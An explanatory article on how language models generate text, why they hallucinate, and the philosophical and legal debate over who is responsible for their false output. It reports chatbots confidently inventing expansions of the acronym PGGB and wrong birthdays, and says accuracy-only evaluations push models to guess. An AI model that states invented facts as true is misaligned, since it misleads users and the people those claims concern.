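# Unpredictable outputs of generative AI: why models produce false or harmful content, and who is responsible

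## How a generative model produces an answer nobody wrote

A generative model is a computer system that produces new text, images or other content after training on a large body of existing material. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, a kind of generative model that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses those probabilities to produce text. People use these systems to look things up, write code, draft letters and deal with customers. Most of the output is usable, but some is false or harmful, and in nearly every such case no person wrote the words or approved them before they appeared. Who should be held responsible for that output depends a good deal on how the model produced it.

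Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three leading chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, though the initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong. The letters do fit the Production Guild of Great Britain, a film and television body that appears in a diagram in the paper. None of the chatbots abstained, the researchers' word for declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek had typed any of these phrases into a list of answers.

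### From a question to a string of tokens

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers (Barolo, 2026), gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Software first splits the user's question into tokens, along with any instructions or documents the company running the chatbot has added. The model then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

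*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this calculation in detail. The model condenses all the text so far into a list of numbers, then compares it with the list it stores for each candidate token. A close match gives the token a high score. The model's weights, often billions of numbers set during training, govern the whole calculation.

The scores are not yet probabilities. They can be negative, and they don't add up to one. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them:

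*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of candidate *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles the scores before converting them, which raises the leading candidate's probability.

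| Temperature | Candidate with score 2 | Candidate with score 1 | Candidate with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to 1.01.)

The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the candidate whose range contains that number. At temperature 1, the first candidate's range is 0 to 0.67, the second's is 0.67 to 0.91, and the third's is 0.91 to 1, so a draw of 0.80 picks the second. At temperature 0.5, the first candidate's range extends to 0.87, so the same draw picks the first. The scores are the same at both temperatures. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it, temperature "does not change what the model knows", only how far sampling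 strays from the most probable token.

After the chosen token is added to the text, the model scores the whole vocabulary again, taking that token into account. This loop repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer or the answer reaches a length limit. Once "Polynomial" follows "PGGB can stand for", every later score depends on it, and the mathematical-sounding "Gaussian" becomes much more likely than before. The loop never looks up an acronym in a table. A chatbot with a search tool can fetch web pages, which often helps, but those pages are added to the text and the same loop writes the reply.

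A generative model can produce an answer nobody wrote even without randomness. A developer can set the software to always choose the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Under fixed conditions, the same question then always gets the same answer. There are too many possible answers for anyone to write them all in advance. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations just 20 tokens long.

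Other generative models, including many that make images, use different mechanics. Their developers don't specify each picture either.

### What developers choose

Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in a huge body of text. One public collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens, and Barolo puts the share from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, at about 85 per cent. After each prediction, the training program computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With the three candidates above, at temperature 1, the penalty is 0.41 if the actual next token was the most probable candidate, 1.41 if it was the second most probable and 2.41 if it was the least probable. The program then adjusts the weights so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller,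 and repeats this process many times.

Nothing in that penalty refers to truth. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate. (Kalai and colleagues argue that this puts statistical pressure on a model to produce some falsehoods even when its training text contains none.)

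Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides complete text. It treats an instruction as the start of a document to continue. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example requests paired with good replies. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, learned from roughly 13,000 such demonstrations by human writers; newer systems often use millions, many of them machine-made. People or automated graders then score the model's replies, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable.

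Demonstrations are the closest anyone comes to writing the model's answers in advance, though not very close. Training on a demonstration changes weights that all the model's other answers also depend on, and a user's next question will almost certainly not be among the examples. Developers choose the data, the training objective, and the tests they use to judge each version. Kalai and colleagues note that developers pick data, designs and training methods partly by their effect on test scores, so a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" shapes the product.

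Sometimes a person did write the answer a user sees. The company behind a chatbot usually gives the model standing instructions, and may also add filters that block some replies and show a fixed message instead.

The model's training therefore optimises something different from what the company sells the model for. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal and may be only implicit in its training data or behaviour, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. A model can meet its objective of predicting the next token well and still fail at its intended purpose, such as helping a company's staff find the right policy document.

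### What "adaptive" and "decision" can mean

People often describe AI systems as adaptive and say they make decisions. Both terms appear in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and it is easy to read too much into them.

In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to produce outputs that meet explicit or implicit objectives. Those outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Adaptiveness means self-learning that changes the system's behaviour during use. In its guidelines, which do not bind the courts, the Commission interprets "may" to mean that adaptiveness is optional, so a chatbot that learns nothing after its release is still an AI system.

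Most chatbots have weights that are fixed at deployment, and developers update them seldom or never (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026, *Learning on the Job*). Retraining costs money and can damage abilities the model already had, and each new version needs a fresh round of safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds that test reports and outside approvals refer to one particular set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once its weights change. That paper is about letting released models update their own weights, but for now such exceptions are mostly found in research.

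A chatbot's replies can change during a conversation, but only because the text the model processes has changed. When a user writes "shorter, please", the replies get shorter because the request is now part of the text the model processes before it scores the next token. The effect is gone in a fresh conversation.

Stored memory extends such effects. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that rewrites the stored material over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore". This changes the text given to the model but not its weights.

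Notes can make a large difference, though. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells memory software, gave an AI customer-service agent 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. After every attempt, the agent wrote itself a lesson to consult next time. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it also saw the correct steps after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. The weights of the model, Mistral Large, did not change. A company that runs such a system therefore can't assume that it will keep behaving as it did in testing.

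Lastly, a developer can train a new version of the model, perhaps partly on users' conversations, and replace the old one with it. OpenAI may train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on, but by default it excludes business customers' chats. This is learning in the full sense, but the developer carries it out and decides when it happens. Claims that a chatbot "taught itself" something after release need checking against these possibilities, because different people control each one.

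"Decision" also needs care because it has two senses. The Commission's guidelines allow that, technically, generated content is a sequence of "predictions" or "decisions", which fits the loop above, where the software selects one token at each step. But the Act lists decisions separately from content, and there the word means a fully automated process that brings about an outcome without human intervention. A recommendation to reject a job applicant becomes a decision in this sense if the system applies it automatically. Choosing "Polynomial" is a decision only in the technical sense. When a model works as an agent, with tools to act on the world, a token choice can lead to a decision in the Act's sense. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, a customer-support agent may check an account, issue a refund or pass the case to a human, and one token sampled differently can change which of these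 it does. Neither sense of the word implies that the machine deliberated or meant anything by its output.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as if it were true. This definition excludes gibberish, which isn't plausible, and fiction that the user asked for, which isn't presented as true. It also excludes accurate instructions for making a poison, however harmful, because they aren't false. If a model makes up a date when asked for a stranger's birthday, OpenAI notes that the date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A correct guess isn't a hallucination, even though the process that produced it was just as unreliable.

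Some hallucinations contradict the prompt itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten tries it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer, 1, could be found by counting the letters in the question, but a model that receives text in chunks has no direct access to individual letters. Other hallucinations contradict facts about the world, or the text that the model learned from. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the same model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The PGGB answers are of this type. The distinction is useful because anyone can check a reply against the prompt, but checking it against the world takes outside knowledge, which the user may have come to the chatbot to get.

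Some writers object to the term "hallucination". Even Kalai and colleagues, who use it, acknowledge that the error differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience, since it involves no perception. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. Others prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without regard for whether it is true. The choice matters because "hallucination" can make a falsehood sound like a misfortune that happened to the machine, whereas "bullshit" draws attention to a product built first to be fluent. "Hallucination" is now the established term, and it does no harm as long as readers don't treat it as a diagnosis.

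### Unspecified, unpredictable, unforeseeable

"Nobody could have known it would say that" is a common defence of a chatbot's output, and it runs together three separate claims.

An output is unspecified if no person wrote it or fixed it in advance. Practically everything a language model produces is unspecified, but an unspecified output can still be predictable, as a pocket calculator's answers are. European law comes close to making this feature part of what an AI system is, since the European Commission illustrates autonomy with a system whose output is not "explicitly and exactly specified by a human". Because nearly all the product's outputs, good and bad, are unspecified, it would be odd if this excused the bad ones.

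An output is unpredictable if nobody could have said beforehand what the prompt would produce. Unpredictability comes in degrees. Someone with access to the weights can calculate the exact probability of each possible next token, such as the 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 above. They can also reproduce a whole answer by running the same calculation with the same random draws, though this is closer to generating the answer early than to predicting it. No shortcut gives the exact words of a long reply to a question nobody has asked yet.

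An output is unforeseeable, in the sense that matters most for responsibility, if a reasonable person in the actor's place would not have expected anything of that *kind*. No one could have predicted the exact words "Perfect Guard Group Buy" for PGGB, but by November 2025 it was highly foreseeable that a chatbot might invent an expansion for obscure initials. Similarly, the managers of a bottling plant can't say which bottle will burst, but they know that some will. OpenAI had explained in September 2025 which errors to expect: few in spelling, where the patterns are regular, and many in arbitrary facts that seldom appear in the training text.

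Whether a harm was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly its kind is defined. A definition as narrow as "this false sentence about this person" would make no chatbot harm foreseeable, while one as broad as "some error or other" would make every such harm foreseeable. Neither is much use, and people can reasonably disagree about how broad the definition should be, especially for behaviour that no test had revealed. Foreseeability also covers what people do with a system. The AI Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour may be expected to bring about, so a provider can't treat every departure from the instructions as unforeseeable.

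### Blame, liability and the parties

Responsibility has at least two meanings. To blame someone morally is to judge that they did wrong without a good excuse, and on most accounts this depends on what they knew and could control. Legal liability is a duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying compensation. The two often go together. Under the law of negligence, a person is liable for failing to take reasonable care, which is close to the everyday idea of fault, and whether the harm was foreseeable is central. But some liability is strict, meaning that the injured party need not prove fault. The owner of a bottling plant may have to pay for an injury from a burst bottle despite having taken every reasonable precaution, so finding nobody to blame doesn't settle whether anybody has to pay. A company may also deserve blame without being liable, if it carelessly releases a product that, by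 luck, injures no one.

The developer trains a model and releases it. The deployer uses a model in its own service, as an airline does when it adds a chatbot to its website. The user types the question. The AI Act uses slightly different terms. Its "provider" includes the developer, but also a firm that has a system built and markets it under its own name. Its "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Under the Act's wording, a lawyer is therefore a deployer when drafting a brief with ChatGPT, but not when planning a holiday with it.

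Each party controls a different part of the process. Developers set the weights. Deployers usually write the standing instructions, choose which documents the model can consult, and decide whether a human checks the reply before it reaches a customer. They can often set the temperature too. Users choose the question and decide what to do with the answer. One company can fill more than one role. When ChatGPT produced "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and the users were a group of researchers that included OpenAI staff.

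## The view that unpredictable outputs leave no one fully responsible

Some philosophers question whether OpenAI is responsible for "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", even though it both developed and deployed ChatGPT. Nobody at the company chose those words or knew they would appear, and people ordinarily excuse someone who neither knew about a harm nor had control over it. If that excuse applies to everyone involved, there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that someone seems to owe an answer for even though no one meets the usual conditions for blame. A wrong acronym does little damage, but the same reasoning would apply to a false accusation or bad medical advice.

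### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the case eighteen years before ChatGPT appeared, with lifts, robot pets and Mars rovers in mind. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The maker of a learning machine does not fix the rules it acts on, because the machine changes them as it runs.
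3. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.
4. Some of these outcomes still seem to call for someone to answer for them.

Many mainstream accounts of responsibility require something like knowledge and control. Matthias thinks that for ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who meets this condition. The manual specifies what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because people don't expect candles to explode.

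No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias describes a lift system in an office tower that analyses the building's traffic and adjusts itself to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it went into service. It may be mathematically proven that the lift's performance will approach the best possible in the long run, but it learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias also thinks people can't realistically give such machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same jobs.

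The weakest step in the argument is the one from "nobody is responsible" to "there is a gap". Matthias also imagines a NASA technician who steers a rover by radio from Earth, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and he is content for society to bear the cost. He says little about why people should look for someone to blame when the lift fails but not when the rover is lost. He also treats blame and legal liability together, although a legislature could make lift manufacturers strictly liable for every such failure without deciding that any of them had done wrong.

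### From lifts to chatbots

A chatbot fits this description badly because its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. An argument about chatbots therefore has to rely instead on the fact that people can't work out the model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, and that nobody specified its answers.

Matthias had already described the opacity of neural networks. In a conventional program, an engineer can inspect every line, find the mistake and fix it. A trained network contains no list of what it has learned, so engineers have to test it with inputs and observe the outputs. This is still broadly true of language models, though researchers have since learned to interpret parts of them.

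However, opacity is a weaker excuse than learning in operation. Tests of a lift that keeps learning go out of date as it changes, but tests of a chatbot with fixed weights stay valid as long as the company runs the same version with the same instructions. A developer can put thousands of questions to the model before release and estimate how often it invents things. The developer can't test every question users might ask, so it can't know whether a particular answer will be invented.

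In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, he writes, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. He gives no further argument, yet once the machine has stopped learning, the whole case depends on this point. (Those who hold developers responsible reply that it is enough to foresee the kind of harm.)

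Matthias's closest example to a chatbot is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, for use in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would hardly ever miss a cancer. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm, because he had done the best he could and the program's limits were clear beforehand. The false alarms were expected, so this excuse depends on the developer's conduct and not on unpredictability. It might cover a company that had reduced invented answers as far as it could and told users plainly about the rest, but it would be much harder to claim for a company that chose between versions of its model by using tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

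Systems with stored memory, such as Tablan and colleagues' note-writing banking agent, are closer to the lift, but the agent's notes are still text that a person can read and delete.

Matthias now emphasises unpredictability in general. In 2023 he told The Irish Times (*This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*) that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss" as more and more AI worked in ways nobody could predict. He also said that AI "is not our main problem". In his view, societies had already got used to large companies and rich people escaping responsibility for their actions, and that gap was much bigger than the one AI creates.

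### Who stands behind a chatbot's word

Guido Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025) bases a new version of the argument on the fact that a chatbot, unlike a lift, tells people things. Philosophers use the term "speech acts" for things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising and ordering. A speech act normally creates duties towards particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays has a duty to that friend, not to the public at large, to say something true and to have good reason for saying it. If the claim is false, the speaker owes the friend an apology or an excuse, whereas a drunk driver answers to the whole community.

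A chatbot's replies also look like assertions and promises. On Löhr's view, when DeepSeek's chatbot answered that PGGB stood for "Perfect Guard Group Buy", somebody should have owed the questioner something. But the chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anything, and no DeepSeek employee had made the assertion and so taken on a duty to the questioner. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

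Most philosophers who have written about chatbots' speech reply that the chatbot is a proxy and the real speaker is the company or its engineers. Löhr accepts this for some cases. A customer who orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and receives socks has a complaint against Amazon, which would also have to answer for racist remarks by Alexa. But he thinks that most of what a sophisticated chatbot says is different. His example is an imaginary "Alexa 2.0", sold with a manual warning that it will need a year or so to adapt to its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, since the device is still learning. Amazon has sold a working product, so in Löhr's view neither the company nor any human is responsible for the cold food. Amazon would become liable only if such mistakes continued after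 the device should have learned to avoid them.

Other critics say the failure of Matthias's lift is just an accident, for which nobody should expect a culprit. Löhr argues that this reply can't work for speech. A person can describe a stalled lift without mentioning anyone's duties, but can hardly describe a conversation with Alexa without words like "said" and "promised", which imply that someone is committed to something. He concludes that people must either broaden the concept of responsibility so that the chatbot itself can bear it, or accept that chatbots don't really speak and that there are no words for what they do. Löhr prefers to broaden the concept.

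The oven example depends heavily on the assumption that the device keeps learning. Löhr believes that many current apps adjust their networks to each user, but most chatbots have fixed weights. A company can't fairly ask its customers to wait for such a chatbot to learn, because the model will keep making the same sort of mistake until the company changes something. The idea that the company vouches for what the chatbot says then looks much stronger.

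The dilemma is also weaker than it seems. People say that a timetable "says" the train leaves at eight without holding the timetable responsible, and they know whom to complain to if it's wrong. Löhr himself cites philosophers who treat chatbots' talk as make-believe or as "proto-assertions", partway to real assertions. But he has a point about the listener. Someone who has acted on a false answer has a personal grievance, which companies' general duty to sell safe products doesn't obviously address.

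### Little credit, full blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that credit for a model's good output has a different standard from blame for a bad one. A person can deserve blame for a bad outcome they caused through carelessness and did not intend, but they deserve credit for a good outcome only if they put in effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice.

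Suppose a pharmacist asks ChatGPT for a leaflet on drug doses and prints the result without checking it. The pharmacist deserves little praise if the leaflet is excellent, because producing it took only a few seconds of work, but still deserves blame if it contains an invented dose and a patient falls ill.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to change some jobs. People who used to write reports may instead supervise a model that writes them, and may have to answer for its errors while getting little recognition for its successes. They call the missing recognition an "achievement gap". The credit a user deserves depends on the skill and effort they put in, which readers can't judge unless the user discloses it. The researchers therefore want journals to require authors to state how they used a language model. They attached such a statement to their own paper, along with the brainstorming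 document ChatGPT produced for them.

The rule behind the asymmetry is old, and it would apply equally to a pharmacist who copied the leaflet from a stranger. It considerably narrows Matthias's responsibility gap. If carelessness is enough for blame, a user who passes on a model's claims unchecked can be at fault even though nobody could have predicted those particular claims. There could be a gap only where everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

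### The critics of the gap

In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under leading theories and the responsibility we strongly intuit that we should assign. A gap can therefore exist even when several people are partly responsible. One of his cases, which did not involve AI, is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts did not punish anyone in proportion. Da Silva finds that most critics either deny that there are gaps or play them down. Others try to fill them, and a few would leave some of them open.

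Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, is among those who deny that responsibility gaps exist. Danaher (2022) summarises his argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If people can trace a machine's harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, nobody is to blame and the demand for a culprit is misguided. Da Silva gives the parallel of a person whose house a storm has destroyed. That person may want to hold someone responsible, but if everyone took reasonable precautions, no one thinks this reveals a gap.

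Defenders of the gap can challenge the comparison with storms. A company built the chatbot, released it and earns money from it, so the demand that somebody answer for a false accusation is harder to dismiss than anger at the weather. Tigard's argument shows that this demand can't be met if it has no proper target, but not that people are wrong to make it.

*Find the Gap* (2024) defends part of Tigard's position by arguing that people constantly act with incomplete knowledge and limited control, and others hold them responsible anyway. If these limits were enough to leave no one responsible, responsibility among humans would make no sense either. But the paper faults Tigard for not explaining what justifies holding people responsible, and proposes that it is justified because it helps make them more responsible. Applied to developers, this reasoning would support holding them responsible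 even for some outputs they couldn't have predicted.

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either the harm is blameless or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine. They think people should worry instead about whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

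In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) doubts that anyone has said when responsibility gaps occur, though he does not rule them out. He imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and releases it without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. The same is true of anyone who acts recklessly or maliciously. Someone who believes in gaps must therefore either hold that a machine's autonomy excuses carelessness, which is very hard to accept, or name conduct that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

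One candidate is the release of a product that its maker knows will sometimes fail. Many people would condemn a firm for knowingly selling kettles if one in fifty gave electric shocks, but might accept a chatbot that got one answer in fifty wrong. This difference seems to come from how serious the failures are and how useful the product is, not from the system's autonomy, so Königs's challenge stands.

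He also argues that gaps would do little harm if they existed. A gap never covers careless or malicious conduct, so blame, claims for damages and punishment would remain available as deterrents. This is his answer to the usual fear that developers who can't justly face them will stop taking care. Königs adds that it may sometimes be fair to make people pay for damage even when they are not to blame. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects that a responsibility gap that leaves people unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. The dispute is largely about words, since Königs had already noted that if a gap is by definition a problem, his claim becomes that there are no gaps at all.

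A harder problem for Königs is that his answer depends on people agreeing on what counts as reasonable care. They can easily agree that an engineer who makes no effort falls short, but they may argue for years about whether a developer that ran many tests and missed one dangerous behaviour took reasonable care. Until they settle that, the incentive to be careful is weaker than he suggests.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but is untroubled by them, arguing that blaming people is a badly flawed practice and that the benefits people associate with it, such as encouraging responsible behaviour, don't depend on it. On this view, the people and agendas behind AI deserve more attention than its opacity does.

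Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. He starts from tragic choices, in which a person must sacrifice one serious obligation to meet another. A doctor with two dying patients, aged 50 and 80, may have time to save only one. Whatever she does, she will fail someone, and the choice can weigh on her afterwards. People cope by telling themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by bearing the burden, or by handing the decision to somebody else, which usually moves the burden to that person. A machine feels no anguish, so delegating to it could reduce the burden, provided that people accept that no one is responsible for what it decides.

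In his Irish Times interview, Matthias replied that letting an AI decide is worse than rolling dice. Dice are at least random, he said, whereas a model's decision rests on values from wherever its makers trained it, and its obscurity can be mistaken for impartiality. Danaher's argument also doesn't help much with hallucinations. He claims only that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and the ones that false statements might create are poor candidates. A false answer about what PGGB stands for, for example, spares nobody a tragic choice.

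### Making the machine answer for itself

People who believe responsibility gaps exist usually want to fill them, but it is hard to do this by having a person volunteer to take responsibility. Da Silva reports a dilemma from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener about chief executives who accept responsibility for what their systems have done. If the executive already deserves the blame, there was no gap, and if not, accepting the blame doesn't make it deserved. Löhr and others therefore look to the machine itself to fill the gap.

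The philosopher Christian List, whose proposal both Danaher and Da Silva discuss, compares some AI systems to companies. People already hold a company responsible as a group agent distinct from its staff, and he thinks they might treat a sufficiently capable AI system the same way. Where the system can't meet the conditions for responsibility, List would make someone else strictly liable for the harm.

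Da Silva's objection is practical. An AI system that can't own or spend money can't pay compensation, and it is unclear what blaming it would achieve. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, make a related point about language models. A human who keeps saying false things loses credibility, and suffers for it. Users can mark down a chatbot's answers as often as they like, but nothing can be bad for a system that has no interests of its own. (If some future system did have interests, this objection would lapse.)

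Löhr's sample dialogues include a chatbot that apologises for a wrong film time and promises to be more careful. Without stored memory, that promise has no effect on the next conversation. Tigard takes a more relaxed view in a later paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*. He observes that people adjust how they deal with the target of a complaint when it lacks the ordinary capacity to understand and respond. That may be a reason to build chatbots that can show where an answer came from. But such an explanation isn't an apology, and Tigard agrees that machines can't answer for themselves as moral agents.

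The law can hold an entity responsible even if it cannot feel remorse. A company has no feelings, but it is a legal person, meaning that it can own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Brensing (2026) proposes legal personhood for AI systems, partly in response to responsibility gaps, and is developing a pilot scheme based on EU limited companies. Courts currently have no such status to apply, and one in Hangzhou, China, has ruled that an AI system is not a legal person.

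The US state of Delaware, where a large share of American companies are registered, may try something close to it. In June 2026, a state committee proposed legislation for a new kind of entity, the artificial intelligence company, or AIC (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) set out the plan that July. An AI agent would run the company's daily affairs. The company could hold property, take on debts, sue and be sued. Its single member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep it adequately funded, and the company would have to keep a log of its activities.

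AICs could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial and could not engage in banking. They would have to tell everyone they dealt with that they were test entities without the state's endorsement, and officials could suspend them or ask a court to dissolve them. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would sit on the committee that admits companies to the trial, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the industry side of the project. *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (The Next Web, 2026) called this overlap "the catch".

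An AIC would have its own money, which answers the objection that a machine can't pay. But that money would be limited, and the plan shields the member from the company's debts unless the member has failed to fund it adequately or has used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Suppose an AIC with $100,000 makes a false statement that costs a customer $1 million. Unless an exception applies or there is insurance, the customer can recover at most a tenth of the loss from the company and nothing from the member. If the member had run the same agent in their own name and a court had found them liable, they would have owed the full $1 million. Owners of ordinary limited companies have a similar shield, but a human manager usually makes the decisions in those companies, and an injured customer can ask whether that person was careless.

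## The view that developers are responsible for what their models say

Holding the existing company responsible is simpler than giving an AI system its own company. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots can't bear responsibility, because they have no consciousness or independent agency, but argues that the firms offering them to the public can. MacCarthy thinks Meta should be liable if its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable.

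Matthias would reply that nobody at Meta could have predicted the advice. Those who hold developers responsible think responsibility doesn't require such a specific prediction, because a developer can foresee that its model will produce falsehoods of that kind without foreseeing a particular one.

### Foreseeing the kind of error

If a chatbot made one false claim in every 1,000 answers about named people, and gave 10 million such answers a day, its developer should expect 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000 false claims a day. The developer couldn't predict which answers would contain them, since each answer would have a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none, but it could predict the daily total closely if the errors were independent. The standard deviation (the usual measure of how far a total strays from its average) would then be √(10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 100, so the total would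 fall between 9,800 and 10,200 on roughly 95 days in 100.

Real errors would cluster because many users ask about the same people, which would widen the range without changing the average. The argument also applies to a far better model. At one false claim per million answers, the developer should still expect ten false claims a day, and a day with none only about once in 60 years.

Most of these claims would do no damage, since an error such as a wrong birthday rarely harms anyone. The developer could check a sample to find out how many accuse somebody of a crime. The general problem has been public for years. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) reported that popular models would "generate false speech about most of us" and warned companies to expect lawsuits.

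American negligence law already works partly in this way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that most state courts don't ask whether a careless person could have foreseen the exact injury. In an example Abungu borrows from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. To decide whether the carelessness is closely enough connected to the injury, courts then ask whether the injury is "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk".

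A developer can still win by describing the harm narrowly. In most states, judges also consider foreseeability earlier, when they decide whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, and many look closely at the particular injury. Abungu wants judges to use broad categories at that stage. Under this approach, they would accept that autonomous AI agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or behaviour that conflicts with what humans intended, and leave the details to the jury. The proposal covers physical and psychological injury by highly autonomous agents, so it wouldn't directly help someone who lost money because of a chatbot's false answer.

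Abungu also disputes that unpredictability is a fact of nature that developers have to live with. Developers chose large neural networks over systems that people can inspect, such as decision trees, because the networks perform better, and Abungu argues that it would be unfair to let them use the result of that choice as an excuse. Abungu considers the reply that the whole industry builds models this way, and answers that courts have often found an industry's customs to be careless. But a decision tree can't draft a letter or answer questions on whatever subject a user raises, so the realistic alternative to an opaque general chatbot was a more limited product or none at all. Developers didn't turn down an equally useful transparent version, though they did choose to release something they couldn't fully predict, which is enough for Abungu's main point.

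Not everyone accepts that developers can foresee even the kinds of errors their models make. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* argues that AI makes unusual, sometimes unforeseeable errors, and that this "foreseeability gap" causes many of the difficulties in applying the law of civil wrongs to AI. The paper proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to track where the parts of their systems came from. The objection is serious when a model does something that no test or earlier incident had suggested, but it has little force when a chatbot invents facts about people, because that is one of the best-known faults of chatbots.

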